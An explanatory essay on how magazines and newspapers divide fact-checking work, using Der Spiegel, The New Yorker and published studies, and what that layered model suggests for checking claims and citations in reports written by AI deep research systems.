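# Layered fact-checking in newsrooms and what it suggests for reviewing AI-generated research claims

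## Who checks facts in a newsroom, and how an AI research report is made

Fact-checking means testing the factual statements in a text against evidence. Magazines and newspapers have done it for about a century, and they divide the work among people with different jobs. Some read a story line by line before it is published, some decide whether to publish it, and others examine statements that are already public. People who read AI-written research now have much the same work to do, but most of them don't have a staff to share it with.

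The reports discussed here come from deep research systems, AI assistants that search many sources and write a long report with citations. Someone then has to decide which of the report's claims to trust. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false and that a reader can check on its own. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) describes reports from Asta, an assistant for scholarly literature, that ran from 1,500 to 4,000 words and typically carried about 78 in-text citations in one round of data collection and 74 in another. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) write in *DeepFact* that a single report may contain hundreds of claims and that verifying one can take hours. Even at a quarter of an hour per citation, a careful reader would need nearly nineteen hours to check a report with 75 citations.

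Even a subject expert looks like a weak safeguard when reading alone. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists, asked each to propose research questions in a field where they had published as first author, and had them judge 40 claims from each AI report on those questions. The claims included hidden test items with known answers. Four in five of these items contained an error that the researchers had planted, modelled on real AI mistakes. Working unaided, the specialists judged 60.8 percent of the hidden items correctly. The test was hard, so this score does not show how accurate they would be on an ordinary page.

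Many publishers have long used layered review, in which several reviewers check a piece in turn, each with a different task. The same division of labour might improve the checking of AI reports, but this is a hypothesis, and it depends on what each newsroom job involves and how the jobs connect.

### Before publication and after it

Fact-checking refers to two different activities, the older of which happens before publication. TIME began hiring people specifically to check its articles before print in the 1920s. The *KSJ Science Editing Handbook* (2020), from the Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT, dates the system to 1923 and *The New Yorker*'s checking department to several years later. An in-house fact-checker is someone other than the writer and editor whom a publication employs to check its own stories before they appear. When the checker finds a mistake, the publication fixes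 it before printing, so readers see only the corrected sentence.

The other activity is external fact-checking, in which a fact-checker checks statements that others have already made public and publishes a verdict, often as a label on a scale from true to false. *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018) calls this political fact-checking and gives PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and Snopes as examples. The fact-checker's product is the correction itself, and the false statement usually stays in circulation alongside it.

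A checker also has more to work with before publication. They can call the writer and open the source file, which contains the documents, notes, recordings and links that the writer hands over so that someone else can check each claim. An outsider has only the published text and whatever else is public. That can be enough to expose a bad report, but only after it has been published. Moon (2026) recounts in *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI hallucinations* that it took an outside investigation to establish that a paper on the benefits of AI, published by the consultancy KPMG in 2025, was full of hallucinations, or statements a model had made up.

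An AI research report falls between the two cases. The person who asked for it is in a publisher's position, because nobody has relied on the text yet and errors are still easy to correct. But that person, like an outsider, often has only the finished text and its links.

### Six roles in two separate processes

*Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (Juneja and Mitra, 2022) gives the fullest description of who does what. Juneja and Mitra interviewed 26 people from 16 fact-checking organisations and newsroom teams on four continents, among them Africa Check, Full Fact, *Der Spiegel* and *The Washington Post*. The video interviews ran from November 2020 to September 2021 and averaged an hour and a half. The researchers began with fact-checkers and editors, the two groups that earlier studies had covered. Those interviewees mentioned colleagues whom the literature had mostly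 ignored, so the researchers recruited those people as well, and the study came to cover six roles.

| Role | What the person works on | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | Proposals for fact-checks, then the written drafts | A decision on what to check; a draft that holds together |
| External fact-checker | Public statements by politicians, social media users and others | A published article with a verdict |
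| In-house fact-checker | A story by the publication's own journalist, with its source file | A list of proposed changes |
| Investigator or researcher | Falsehoods that keep coming back | A long report on the pattern and its origin |
| Social media manager | Finished fact-checks | Posts, videos and graphics that spread them |
| Advocator | Public data, official policy, training | Better statistics and more trained checkers |

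The labels mostly come from the researchers' own analysis and may not match people's job titles. One of the advocators, for example, was called a partnerships manager. At some organisations one person filled several of the six roles, and one participant did both editorial and advocacy work. Only the first four roles in the table bear directly on whether a given claim is right, though the advocators' efforts to get governments to publish usable statistics affect what a checker can look up.

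Here, an editor decides what to check, tests whether the piece is coherent and decides whether to publish it. In the study, news desk editors and copy editors share this job. News desk editors approve or reject proposals, and copy editors take a written fact-check through two or three rounds of revision. An investigator studies patterns in recurring falsehoods and traces where they come from.

Several limits affect what can be borrowed from the study. Most of the organisations had signed up to the International Fact-Checking Network, which sets common standards for external fact-checkers, or worked closely with organisations that had, so their practices may be tidier than those elsewhere. The setting has also changed, because some of the external fact-checkers partnered with Facebook, whose owner, Meta, has since ended its third-party fact-checking programme (Nieman Reports, *The Case for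 Facts*, 2025). The study relies on interviews, which record what people say they do. Juneja and Mitra did not count how many errors any role catches or misses, so the study can support claims about how newsrooms organise checking, but not about how well that arrangement works.

The interviews describe these roles as parts of two separate processes, external and in-house fact-checking. An external fact-check begins when a fact-checker spots a dubious statement and pitches it to a news desk editor. If the editor agrees, the fact-checker saves a copy of the statement, finds out where it came from, gathers evidence, decides on a verdict and writes the article. Copy editors work on that article, and a social media manager promotes it. An in-house check begins with a journalist's unpublished story and ends when the checker's questions and corrections go back to the journalist. The same organization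 can run both processes, but Juneja and Mitra describe no case in which an in-house checker passes a story on to an external one.

Investigators join only sometimes, from the external side. One of them explained that when a certain type of misinformation turns up every day, "debunking each individual one will not help", so the fact-checking team refers the case to investigators, who look for the accounts and narratives behind it. The investigators follow up on patterns the fact-checkers have noticed rather than review every finished fact-check.

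A review that sent an AI report to a line-by-line checker, then to an editor, then to an outside checker and finally to an investigator would be a new arrangement of existing newsroom roles. Each step would involve a handoff, the point at which a text and responsibility for it pass from one person or program to the next. Newsrooms have long experience with some of these handoffs, such as from writer to in-house checker or from external fact-checker to investigator, but these interviews record no experience with handoffs from an inside checker to an outside one. Evidence about each role separately does not show how well the whole chain would work.

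### The magazine model and the newspaper model

Borel and colleagues distinguish two systems for checking facts before publication. In the magazine model, a fact-checker who had no part in reporting, writing or editing the story goes through it line by line, comparing each claim with the source material and sometimes interviewing people again. The newspaper model has no separate fact-checker. The reporter is responsible for the facts, editors question claims that sound doubtful, and copy editors may confirm names, titles and figures. A magazine checker is supposed to check everything, including sentences that seem fine, whereas a newspaper editor checks what seems wrong.

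The newspaper model can therefore miss plausible errors, such as a wrong date in a confidently worded sentence, because they give an editor no reason to stop and check.

But the magazine model is expensive. In *Vaunted*, an article about *The New Yorker*'s own checkers, Helfand (2025) reports that the draft contained 79 errors and that being checked takes maybe a dozen hours on the phone. The magazine's checking department had nearly 30 people when a staff member wrote the account excerpted in beSpacific's *What's a Fact Anyway*. Few outlets can afford anything similar. Borel and colleagues gathered 301 survey responses and 91 interviews from editors, journalists, fact-checkers and journalism teachers, mostly in the United States. They found that 34 percent of outlets covering science gave the work to designated fact-checkers and 15 percent gave it to copy editors. The rest left it to some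 combination of the journalists and editors who had produced the story.

Many publications therefore mix the two. In the hybrid model that the Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT describes, short news items are checked as they would be at a newspaper, while long or complicated features get a separate checker. High-stakes stories of any length, such as one that accuses a scientist of fraud, also get a separate checker. If the checker and writer can't agree, the editor usually decides.

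Someone who reads an AI report and checks the two or three citations that look odd is using the newspaper model, probably without having chosen it. The AI system fills the reporter's role, writing the report and getting its facts right, and the reader acts as the editor who questions them. But a newspaper reporter has a reputation to protect and can be held accountable later for a mistake. Neither is true of software in the same way, so the case for a separate checker, if the budget allows one, is stronger for AI reports than for newspapers.

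George Johnson, a veteran science writer, gave Borel and colleagues the usual argument for more reviewers. He compared checking to a series of nets, in which the second or third may catch what slips through the first, and added that many newsrooms have only one or two nets left. More reviewers help only if they tend to miss different errors. When several reviewers miss an error for the same reason, they have a shared blind spot. If the writer, the checker and the editor all trust the same mistaken reference book, a fourth person who trusts it too won't catch the mistake.

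### How a deep research system writes a report

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, distinguish two kinds of system that people tend to confuse. A deep search system looks for a specific fact. A deep research system combines many sources into a structured report, so its main difficulty is reconciling what it finds. Both can use the same two tools. A search tool takes a query and returns a ranked list of titles, web addresses and short excerpts, and a fetch tool takes an address and returns the page's content. In their notation, the system collects a pool of evidence *D* and then generates a report *r* = *f*(*q*, *D*), where *q* is the user's question and *f* is the language model.

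Making an AI research report takes four steps: searching, note-taking, assembling and citing. Most current systems divide these steps among several agents, each of which is one AI model run with its own task and inputs. One agent, the orchestrator, directs the others and assembles the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of two leading open-source examples, Nvidia's AI-Q and MS-Agent.

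Searching starts from a plan. AI-Q's planner agent draws up the outline, while in MS-Agent the orchestrator writes the plan before the system has looked at any web pages. A search engine then retrieves pages, and an agent called the searcher compresses them into summaries and verbatim snippets.

Another agent, the researcher, reads what the searcher has produced and writes notes in prose, with citations. Designs vary at this stage. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes one in which several reader agents extract snippets from documents and tag each with an identifier that leads back to its source. An aggregator agent then removes duplicates, reconciles or flags conflicts, and discards weak evidence. Discarding weak evidence is an editorial judgement, and the aggregator makes it before any of the report is written.

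Assembling means turning the notes into the text that the user will read. In AI-Q, the orchestrator does this with a top-tier model, which also handles planning, while the researcher takes the notes with a small, weaker model. MS-Agent uses GPT-5 as the orchestrator, GPT-5 nano as the searcher that condenses the sources, and GPT-5 mini as a separate reporter that writes the report one chapter at a time.

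Much of the report here comes from notes about the evidence, whereas in the formula above it comes from the question and the evidence pool. Journalists distinguish a primary source (the original document, dataset, recording or witness) from someone's account of it. By that standard, an orchestrator may be working from an account of an account, and it can cite a page it hasn't read. Hirsch and colleagues compare passing information between agents to a game of telephone, in which both the content and the citations can get corrupted.

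Citing sources is partly bookkeeping. The system described in *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems* tracks the identifiers separately, inserts the citations and produces the reference list. Anthropic's Claude Research has a lead agent, subagents that search in parallel and another subagent that handles citations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*.

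The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that divides the work differently and puts more effort into the plan. Several planners search independently and propose outlines, a judge merges them, a critic looks for missing questions and a reviser fills the gaps. Each researcher then receives the whole plan, gathers evidence for one section and writes that section directly from the evidence, so no separate writer has to depend on the researcher's summary. Software joins the sections in order. A Global Editor reads the full draft, decides which section should keep any repeated material and points out conflicts. Local Editors then make the changes.

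LongCat's editors do only one part of a newsroom editor's job, which is making the pieces fit together. They work from the facts and citations already in the draft and do not revisit the research. If a researcher has misread a source, the editors can improve the wording without correcting the mistake. In the two systems that Hirsch and colleagues diagram, the orchestrator also revises its own report. A magazine would not count that as a fact-check, because its checkers cannot be people who helped make the story.

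Citation recall and citation precision measure how well a finished report's citations support its claims. Recall is the share of claims needing a citation that their cited sources support. If a report makes 100 such claims and the cited sources support 80 of them, its recall is 80 percent. Precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. If the same report has 120 citations and 90 of them support their claims, its precision is 75 percent. A report can score well on one measure and badly on the other. For instance, if it attaches five links to every sentence and only one of them supports the claim, it can have high recall but low precision.

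Both measures check only whether the cited page supports the claim, so they don't detect what a report has left out. As Huang and colleagues point out, a text can also support a claim while being outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Overall quality grades don't make up for these limits. In *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, Wu (2026) compared individual claims in reports with the evidence the systems had retrieved, and found that strong systems could omit key evidence and attribute claims to the wrong source while their rubric scores stayed stable.

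## Checking a story line by line before publication

An in-house check begins when the writing is almost finished. The Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT recommends waiting until the writer and editor have settled the structure and the sourcing. Otherwise the checker could spend a day on sentences that are later cut.

The writer then hands over the source file and an annotated copy of the draft. Footnotes or comments give the origin of every fact, down to the timestamp in a recording or the page in a book. Peter Canby, who ran the checking department at *The New Yorker*, told a 2010 conference in Hamburg that the magazine asked writers for clippings, websites, notebooks, tapes, transcripts and their sources' telephone numbers. His talk appears in *Fact-Checking*, a volume from the German journalists' association Netzwerk Recherche. At least nine editors told Borel and colleagues that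 the quality of the material writers handed over varied greatly from one journalist to another, even where the outlet had guidelines.

Citations in a deep research report serve roughly the same purpose as these annotations. But if a citation only links to a long document, the checker has to find the supporting passage.

### From sentences to separate claims

The checker reads the whole piece at least once before going through it line by line, to find the claims that the rest of the story depends on. If one of them fails, the Knight program advises telling the editor immediately instead of saving the problem for the final list of changes. There is little point in checking the spelling of names in a story that may not run. The program also lists claims that always need strong evidence, including "scientists say" statements, findings that contradict most earlier studies, accusations of wrongdoing,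 and advice about diets or medical devices that could hurt someone.

Next, the checker splits sentences into claims. Under *Der Spiegel*'s written rules, checkers must underline every checkable detail about a person or thing, and one sentence may contain several. They give each detail a standard mark for right, wrong or impossible to establish. Correct details get a tick, and corrections go in the margin in red, with their source. Anyone who picks up the page can then see which details the checker has confirmed and which have no mark because nobody has dealt with them yet.

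The order of work depends on the deadline. When time is short, *Der Spiegel*'s checkers stop going line by line and start with the facts that are clearly their department's responsibility. Digiday's 2017 article *Inside Spiegel’s 70-person fact-checking team* reported that when they had only about 30 minutes to check an online story, they put dates, names, quotations and the trustworthiness of sources first. These details are quick to check, but errors in them aren't necessarily the most damaging. A checker with more time can start with the most doubtful claims, or with those that will take longest to check, such as claims that depend on someone returning a call.

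Starting early has a drawback when the text is still changing, as Canby found with Seymour Hersh's investigative articles. A first draft might arrive on Monday for an issue that went to press on Friday, and the text kept changing until then. The checkers used to wait until Wednesday or Thursday to send questions to the Pentagon or the White House, because they wanted a complete list. Officials complained of being ambushed. The checkers had reduced the list to nine or ten fairly general questions, which Canby thought the officials could have answered quickly if they had wanted to.

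Checkers also save up their questions for the writer. At the German weekly *Stern*, they work through the text first, then discuss the open points with the writer. This interrupts the writer less, and a checker who has seen the whole text can tell which questions still matter.

### Following a claim back to its source

*Should Science Journalists Know Science?* (Fairbank, 2025) gives the general rule that each fact needs at least one authoritative source or several independent non-authoritative ones. A source can be authoritative about one fact but not another. For instance, parents of unvaccinated children can speak with authority about their own experiences but not about whether vaccines cause autism.

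Klaus Falkenberg, a checker at *Der Spiegel*, used a sentence about coffee to show the Hamburg conference how this works. The writer had called coffee the world's second-biggest commodity market after oil, and had a newspaper article to support it. Falkenberg found 29 articles in the magazine's archive that made the same claim without giving a source. Wikipedia had a narrower version, that coffee was the second most valuable product exported by developing countries, and credited it to an article in a trade journal. That article referred to the International Coffee Organization and two United Nations bodies, one for food and agriculture and one for trade.

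The coffee organisation gave only quantities, so Falkenberg turned to the food and agriculture database for values. It listed the trade in raw coffee at $13.6 billion in 2007, behind wheat, soya, wine, maize and chicken. The trade body's figures showed that even the narrower version had been out of date for years. Finally, Falkenberg checked whether the claim held for commodity exchanges, but coffee contracts ranked 18th there. After 20 minutes of searching, the sentence had proved false and came out of the story.

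Those 29 articles were probably repeating one another, which would make them a single source at best. A checker who compared the sentence only with the writer's newspaper article would have passed it. Citation recall and precision would not have exposed the error either, because the article did support the claim. Under *Der Spiegel*'s rules, checkers guard against this by consulting sources other than the writer's, and better ones if possible.

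Magazines differ on when checkers should consult the writer's material. *Organizing the newsroom for better and accurate investigative reporting* describes checkers at *Der Spiegel* who first compare the draft with that material and then look for independent sources, using a wider range for crucial passages. *Stern*'s checkers first confirm as much as they can without the writer's help, then turn to the annotated version. Neither account gives figures on which order catches more errors. *Stern*'s order probably takes longer, but its checkers see the evidence before they see how the writer interpreted it.

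### Going back to the people in the story

Checkers often can't confirm from documents what someone said or saw, so they telephone the people in the story. At *The New Yorker* they go over the substance of a quotation without reading it word for word. They also read the reporter's notes or listen to the tape before calling, because people sometimes deny what they said. A checker who knows what is in the notes can invite a source to correct factual mistakes without letting them rewrite the interview.

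In 1983 *The New Yorker* published two articles by Janet Malcolm about the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson, who denied saying some of the things they quoted and sued for libel. Sarah Smith, a former checker at the magazine who later became managing editor of *The New York Times Magazine*, told the Hamburg conference that the checker had talked to Masson extensively about other facts. But checkers at the time didn't routinely examine a writer's notes or discuss quotations with the speaker. Smith said the newer practice was a direct result of the case, which lasted until 1994.

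Journalists disagree about how much of the text a checker may reveal when calling a source. Nineteen editors told Borel and colleagues that they don't let anyone share unpublished material with sources during a check. Heidi Schultz, a checker at *National Geographic*, thought the magazine's ban on showing the wording caused its own problems. A source who hears only a paraphrase may answer a slightly different question from the one the checker needs answered.

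### Opinions, vague claims and late changes

Checkers don't usually rule on opinions. If an economist in a story calls a new tax reckless, the checker can confirm that the economist said so and holds the post the story mentions, but doesn't decide whether the tax is reckless. Fairbank asks checkers to also test the information inside a quotation and the factual basis of an opinion. If the economist calls the tax reckless because a similar one doubled unemployment elsewhere, the checker would look up the unemployment figures. Outlets may be more lenient with experts who write for them. *Aeon*, which mostly publishes essays by specialists, told Borel and colleagues that its checkers do only an abbreviated check.

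Checkers can't test a vague claim until it is made more specific. If a story says "many residents are worried", a checker can ask the writer which residents and how many. Fairbank lists three remedies if the evidence still falls short: rephrase the claim, remove it, or tell readers that the evidence is insufficient. *Der Spiegel* requires its checkers to tell the writer about anything they could not verify. Unverified claims could easily get through because nobody had shown them to be false.

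At the end of the process at *Der Spiegel*, the checker and writer agree on a final version in what the magazine calls a handover conversation. The editorial staff enter the changes, and the checkers then review those changes and anything else added in the meantime. They mark any correction the editorial staff did not make as "not adopted". This second check matters because a late edit can put an error into a sentence the checker has already passed.

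### One paragraph, five claims

Suppose that a magazine has a feature arguing that new street lights are wiping out a town's moths. The town, the people and the study are all invented:

> In 2019 Ostley replaced its 4,200 street lamps with LEDs, halving its lighting bill. Since then, moth numbers have fallen by 40 percent, according to the ecologist Ana Reyes. "These lamps are a disaster for insects," she says. Experts agree that other towns should wait.

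| Claim | What the source file contains | What the checker finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostley replaced 4,200 lamps in 2019 | A council press release announcing the plan | The completion report confirms the number but dates the end of the work to 2021 | Change to "between 2019 and 2021" |
| The new lamps halved the lighting bill | Notes from an interview with a council engineer | The accounts show that electricity use halved, but the bill fell by less than a third because prices rose | Change to "halving the electricity it uses for lighting" |
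| Moth numbers have fallen by 40 percent since then | A newspaper article about Reyes's study | The study compared new and old lamps during one summer and found 40 percent fewer moths under the new ones | Wrong; tell the editor at once |
| Reyes called the lamps a disaster for insects | A recording with a timestamp | The words match, and Reyes confirms the substance by phone | Keep, as Reyes's opinion |
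| Experts agree that other towns should wait | The interview with Reyes | The writer can't name a second expert | Attribute the view to Reyes alone |

The checker would start with the claim about moths, since the whole feature depends on it. Reyes's study found a difference between two kinds of lamp, not a decline over time. The moths might have gone somewhere else. The editor has to decide whether to rebuild the feature around what the study found, send the writer back for more reporting, or drop the piece. The other corrections can wait until the editor decides.

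An editor following the newspaper model might question "experts agree", but the claims about the bill and the moths both include exact figures and a plausible source. The checker finds the problems in them only by opening the accounts and the study.

### How many outlets do this, and how long it takes

Few outlets check this way. In Borel and colleagues' 2018 survey, 34 percent of outlets had designated fact-checkers, but only 79 outlets were counted because most of the other responses came from individual journalists and checkers. In Germany, Netzwerk Recherche cites a 2006 survey in which six of 259 newsrooms had a department that checked stories for accuracy. *Fact-Checking in deutschen Printredaktionen* (Weiß, 2010) lists *Der Spiegel*, *Stern*, *Focus*, *Brand Eins* and the *GEO* magazines among the publications with specialist checkers. These figures are old, and newsroom budgets and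 software have changed a good deal since.

Many checkers also seem to learn the job with little formal help. Borel and colleagues found that 61 percent of outlets gave their checkers no written guidelines and 57 percent gave them no training. The training figure is uncertain, because a later passage gives 57 percent as the share of outlets that did provide training. According to the study's summary, most outlets hiring independent checkers offered no specific training or guidelines. Of the 35 checkers who responded, however, 83 percent said they had received guidelines from an outlet and 60 percent said they had been trained at work. The researchers suspected that they had reached more people from the better-organised outlets. One editor avoided written guidelines on a lawyer's advice, because departing from them could make a lawsuit harder to defend.

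*Discover* magazine's targets allowed three to four hours to check a 235-word item and up to 25 hours for a 3,100-word feature. The feature target works out to about 124 words an hour. At that pace, each of the Asta reports described earlier would take between 12 and 32 hours to check. The comparison is loose, because a magazine check includes telephone calls that a summary of published papers might not need, but a paragraph summarising several papers may contain more claims than a paragraph of narrative.

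### What checkers catch and what still gets published

*Der Spiegel*'s documentation department began as an archive and started checking stories in the 1950s. In 1955 the archivist, Maria Rank, pointed out a mistake in a published story about a dentist, and the magazine's founder, Rudolf Augstein, told her to check such things beforehand in future. By 2010 about 70 people worked on checking and research, organised by subject like the editorial desks. According to the Online News Association's *Case Study*, the magazine has since developed an AI tool that scores each statement and flags doubtful ones for human checkers.

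In 2008 a student counted 1,153 changes that the department had made to a single issue. Excluding spelling and style, these included 559 errors and 400 imprecise statements, of which more than 85 percent were rated relevant or very relevant. The checkers had proposed about 1,400 changes. The editorial staff adopted just under three-quarters of them unchanged and another 15 percent in substance, and rejected about one in eight. These figures come from the department's own summary of the student's thesis, and the rounded percentages don't quite match the total of 1,153. The issue may also be unrepresentative, although a panel report from Netzwerk Recherche (2015) on its 2009 conference also gives a high average of about ten errors per page removed before printing.

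A count like the student's includes only the errors that checkers caught. Calculating their catch rate, the share of all errors they caught, also requires the number they missed. The department caught 559 errors, which would be a catch rate of 90 percent if it missed 62 others, but 50 percent if it missed another 559.

Researchers have more systematically studied errors that survive into print, mostly in newspapers. Scott Maier of the University of Oregon and Philip Meyer of the University of North Carolina collected 7,600 stories from 22 American newspapers and sent each to the main person it cited, with a questionnaire about its accuracy. Sixty-eight percent replied, and they found at least one factual error in 48 percent of the stories. Inaccurate stories had three errors on average. Misquotation was the most common, followed by wrong headlines and wrong numbers. Most of the mistakes were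 fairly small, averaging 2.8 on a severity scale from 1 to 7.

A later study used the same method on five Swiss and five Italian newspapers, and found factual errors in 60 percent of the Swiss stories and 52 percent of the Italian ones. The Italian figure is weak because only 15 percent of sources there replied. All three rates depend on the judgment of people who appeared in the stories, and Maier warned that Europeans might be stricter judges. Published corrections would be a worse guide to error rates, because many errors are never corrected. Borel and colleagues cite a 2007 study of ten daily newspapers in which 97 percent of errors went uncorrected.

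Maier also asked about stories that were technically correct but misleading. Sources reported such problems in 47 percent of the American stories, and the most common complaint was that essential information was missing. A line-by-line check is less suited to catching omissions, because the checker has no sentence to underline. Fairbank and the Knight program both still expect checkers to look for them, which means reading beyond the claims on the page.

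Maier's surveys did not compare checked stories with unchecked ones, so they don't show whether newspapers have so many errors because they lack separate checkers. Canby said that *The New Yorker* typically had one or two small mistakes in each issue, but that is an insider's estimate and wasn't based on sending every article back to its sources. A fair test would survey sources in the same way at publications with and without separate checkers. It would be better still to assign similar stories at random to a full check or none.

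The open questions Bertram Weiß listed in the Hamburg volume include the effect of dropping checks and whether writers become careless when they know that someone will check their work. If they do, some of the errors that checkers catch are ones that writers would have avoided had they not expected a check. The evidence so far supports the narrower conclusion that checkers remove many errors that would have reached print unless someone else noticed them.

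### When the source file is wrong

A check against the writer's file can be only as good as the file. Katie Palmer, then an editor at *WIRED*, told Borel and colleagues that it was easy to find a study to support almost any conclusion. She wanted checkers to find out whether a result was an anomaly or fitted decades of other research. A checker may correctly confirm that a cited study says what the writer claims and still approve a misleading sentence.

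The file can also be deceptive, as it was with Claas Relotius, a reporter whose fabrications got into *Der Spiegel* despite its checkers. The checkers and editors later re-examined all of his texts, according to the magazine's published commission report. A deep research system can create a similar problem without any deception. If an agent misreads a source and records the error in its notes, a checker who compares the report with those notes will find that they agree. The checker has to open the original source to discover that both are wrong.

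## Software that checks a report's claims against its citations

A person needs many hours to open every source a long report cites. Software can do it much faster, and researchers have built programs that check an AI report roughly as an in-house checker would check a magazine story. These programs have mainly served to grade AI systems rather than to correct a report before someone relies on it, but the steps are the same for both. The program splits the report into claims, restores the context each claim needs, decides which claims need a citation, fetches the cited pages and asks a language model, known as the judge, whether each page supports its claim.

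### From a report to a list of verdicts

Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". The sentence contains one claim about each state, but a program could also extract "California exists". Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by judging whole sentences. If any part of a sentence lacks support, the whole sentence fails, and the reader has to find the faulty part.

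A claim can also change meaning when taken out of its paragraph. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast episode about electric vehicles in which John Smith defends government regulations. A program that extracts only "John Smith supports government regulations" might find evidence that Smith opposes health care regulations and call the claim false, although the original sentence was right. To test for missing context, they write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, look up evidence for both versions and check whether the verdicts differ.

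Their own program, Claimify, puts inferred context in square brackets so that a reader can see what it added. If a sentence has two possible readings and the surrounding text doesn't settle which is meant, Claimify extracts no claims from it, whereas a magazine checker would ask the writer. Anyone who uses such a program needs to see the list of skipped sentences, because nobody has checked them.

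Next, the program identifies which claims need a citation. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) requires a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic". The prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) requires one for a number, a comparison or another concrete fact, but not for a transition or a summary of claims that already have citations. A claim that needs a citation and lacks one counts as unsupported.

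Writers don't repeat a citation after every sentence, so the program also has to work out which sentences each citation covers. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. *DEER* (Han, Kim et al., 2025) uses a model to trace which earlier sentences a claim depends on. In its example, one sentence cites a source for solar cells that passed 45 percent efficiency in the laboratory, and the next attributes the increase to layers of different semiconductors. The program checks the second sentence against the first one's source. A later claim that the panels could withstand a Category 4 hurricane depends on no earlier citation, so the program records it as unsourced.

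Fetching a page can fail for reasons unrelated to the report. Yu and colleagues list deleted pages, video and blocks on automated access. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, audited biomedical citations and at first counted a database's temporary refusals as missing records, which inflated the number of invented citations more than tenfold. A program therefore needs a separate mark for pages it couldn't open, much like the one *Der Spiegel*'s checkers use for details impossible to establish.

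The judge then compares the claim with the page. In Onweller and colleagues' program, a claim passes if the page supports its facts or is consistent with them. It fails if the page contradicts the facts, omits them or leaves them uncertain, so a failed claim may still be true.

Each step can introduce errors. Han and colleagues measured their judge with the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 100. The judge scored 91.6 with the full text of the cited pages and 87.3 when the program selected only the passages that looked relevant, but selecting passages reduced the cost from $3.46 to $0.95 per thousand claims. The extraction step found 90.7 percent of the claims that human annotators had identified, so about 9 percent never reached the judge. Hirsch and colleagues compared their own program's verdicts with human labels on 50 sentences, and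 76 percent matched exactly. There were six possible labels, so some mismatches may have been between two kinds of error.

### Calculating recall and precision

The verdicts are used to calculate citation recall (supported claims ÷ claims that need a citation) and citation precision (supporting citations ÷ all citations). If a report's sources support 35 of the 50 claims that need a citation, recall is 35 ÷ 50 = 0.70. If 48 of its 60 citations support the claim they accompany, precision is 48 ÷ 60 = 0.80. Someone correcting the report would have 15 claims and 12 citations to look at. A claim that needs a citation but has none lowers recall and does not affect precision.

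Citations that support only part of a sentence are harder to count. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that credits cycling with better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol, citing one page for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so the sentence counts towards recall and both citations count towards precision. If the two pages together had left part of the sentence unsupported, neither citation would have counted.

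In early 2023, 34 human annotators used these rules to audit four search engines that write their own answers, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. Recall averaged 51.5 percent and precision 74.5 percent. Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations.

Later programs use the same names for looser measures. The precision prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC*, for example, accepts a citation if it supports some of the claim's key points. In a sample of 4,649 real citations, Jeong found that 37.4 percent fully supported their claim, 46.7 percent partly supported it and 15.9 percent did not support it. (Another passage puts the partial share at 28.1 percent.) Precision for the same citations could therefore be 37 percent or 84 percent, depending on whether partial support counts.

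### Four separate questions

A reader checking a citation may be asking any of four questions, and the answers can differ for the same citation. In Jeong's audit, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine had stayed about 91 percent effective, which was roughly right, but the record number it cited led to a study of eye disease. The sentence about coffee that Klaus Falkenberg checked at *Der Spiegel* was false, even though its source supported it.

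| Question | Vaccine claim | Coffee claim | What current software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Yes | Yes | Answers it fairly well, with false alarms |
| Does it support the claim? | No | Yes | Answers it for most claims, with more errors |
| Is it reliable? | Perhaps, on eye disease | Not on commodity trade | Seldom tests it separately |
| Is the claim true? | Roughly | No | A few programs try, at a higher cost |

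Most citation checkers answer only the first two questions.

### Whether the source exists

Language models have often invented references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), a bibliographic search failed to find the cited title for 55.4 percent of 24,518 responses. The rate was lower for some newer models, at 14.5 percent for GPT-5.5 and 10.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, which declined to give a reference 52.1 percent of the time.

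Agents that look up their sources seem to invent far fewer of them. Jeong gave three models ten biomedical search tools and found that about 35 of their 4,863 citations (0.7 percent) led to no real record. GLM-5.1 did much worse than the other two models, mainly because it supplied clinical trial numbers from memory.

Invented references still get into print. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) report in *HALLMARK* that the company GPTZero checked the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and found 53 with fabricated citations that had passed peer review. *MuninAI* (2026) cites an audit that estimated there were around 146,000 fabricated citations in preprints and journal articles from 2025.

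Kim and colleagues tested 13 tools on real references and fake ones, which were either altered or invented. The simplest tool only looked up each reference's DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication. It wrongly flagged just 4.3 percent of the real references but caught only 21.8 percent of the fake ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91.1 percent of the fake references but wrongly flagged 70.2 percent of the real ones. Claude Opus 4.7 caught almost as many fakes, 90.6 percent, and wrongly flagged 15.4 percent of the real references.

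Even that rate creates a lot of work when most references are real. If a report has 75 references and two are invented, a tool with Opus 4.7's rates would probably catch both but also flag about 11 real ones. Access to databases raised GPT-5.1's detection rate from 83.7 to 96.7 percent, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 41.1 to 47.8 percent, because the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing.

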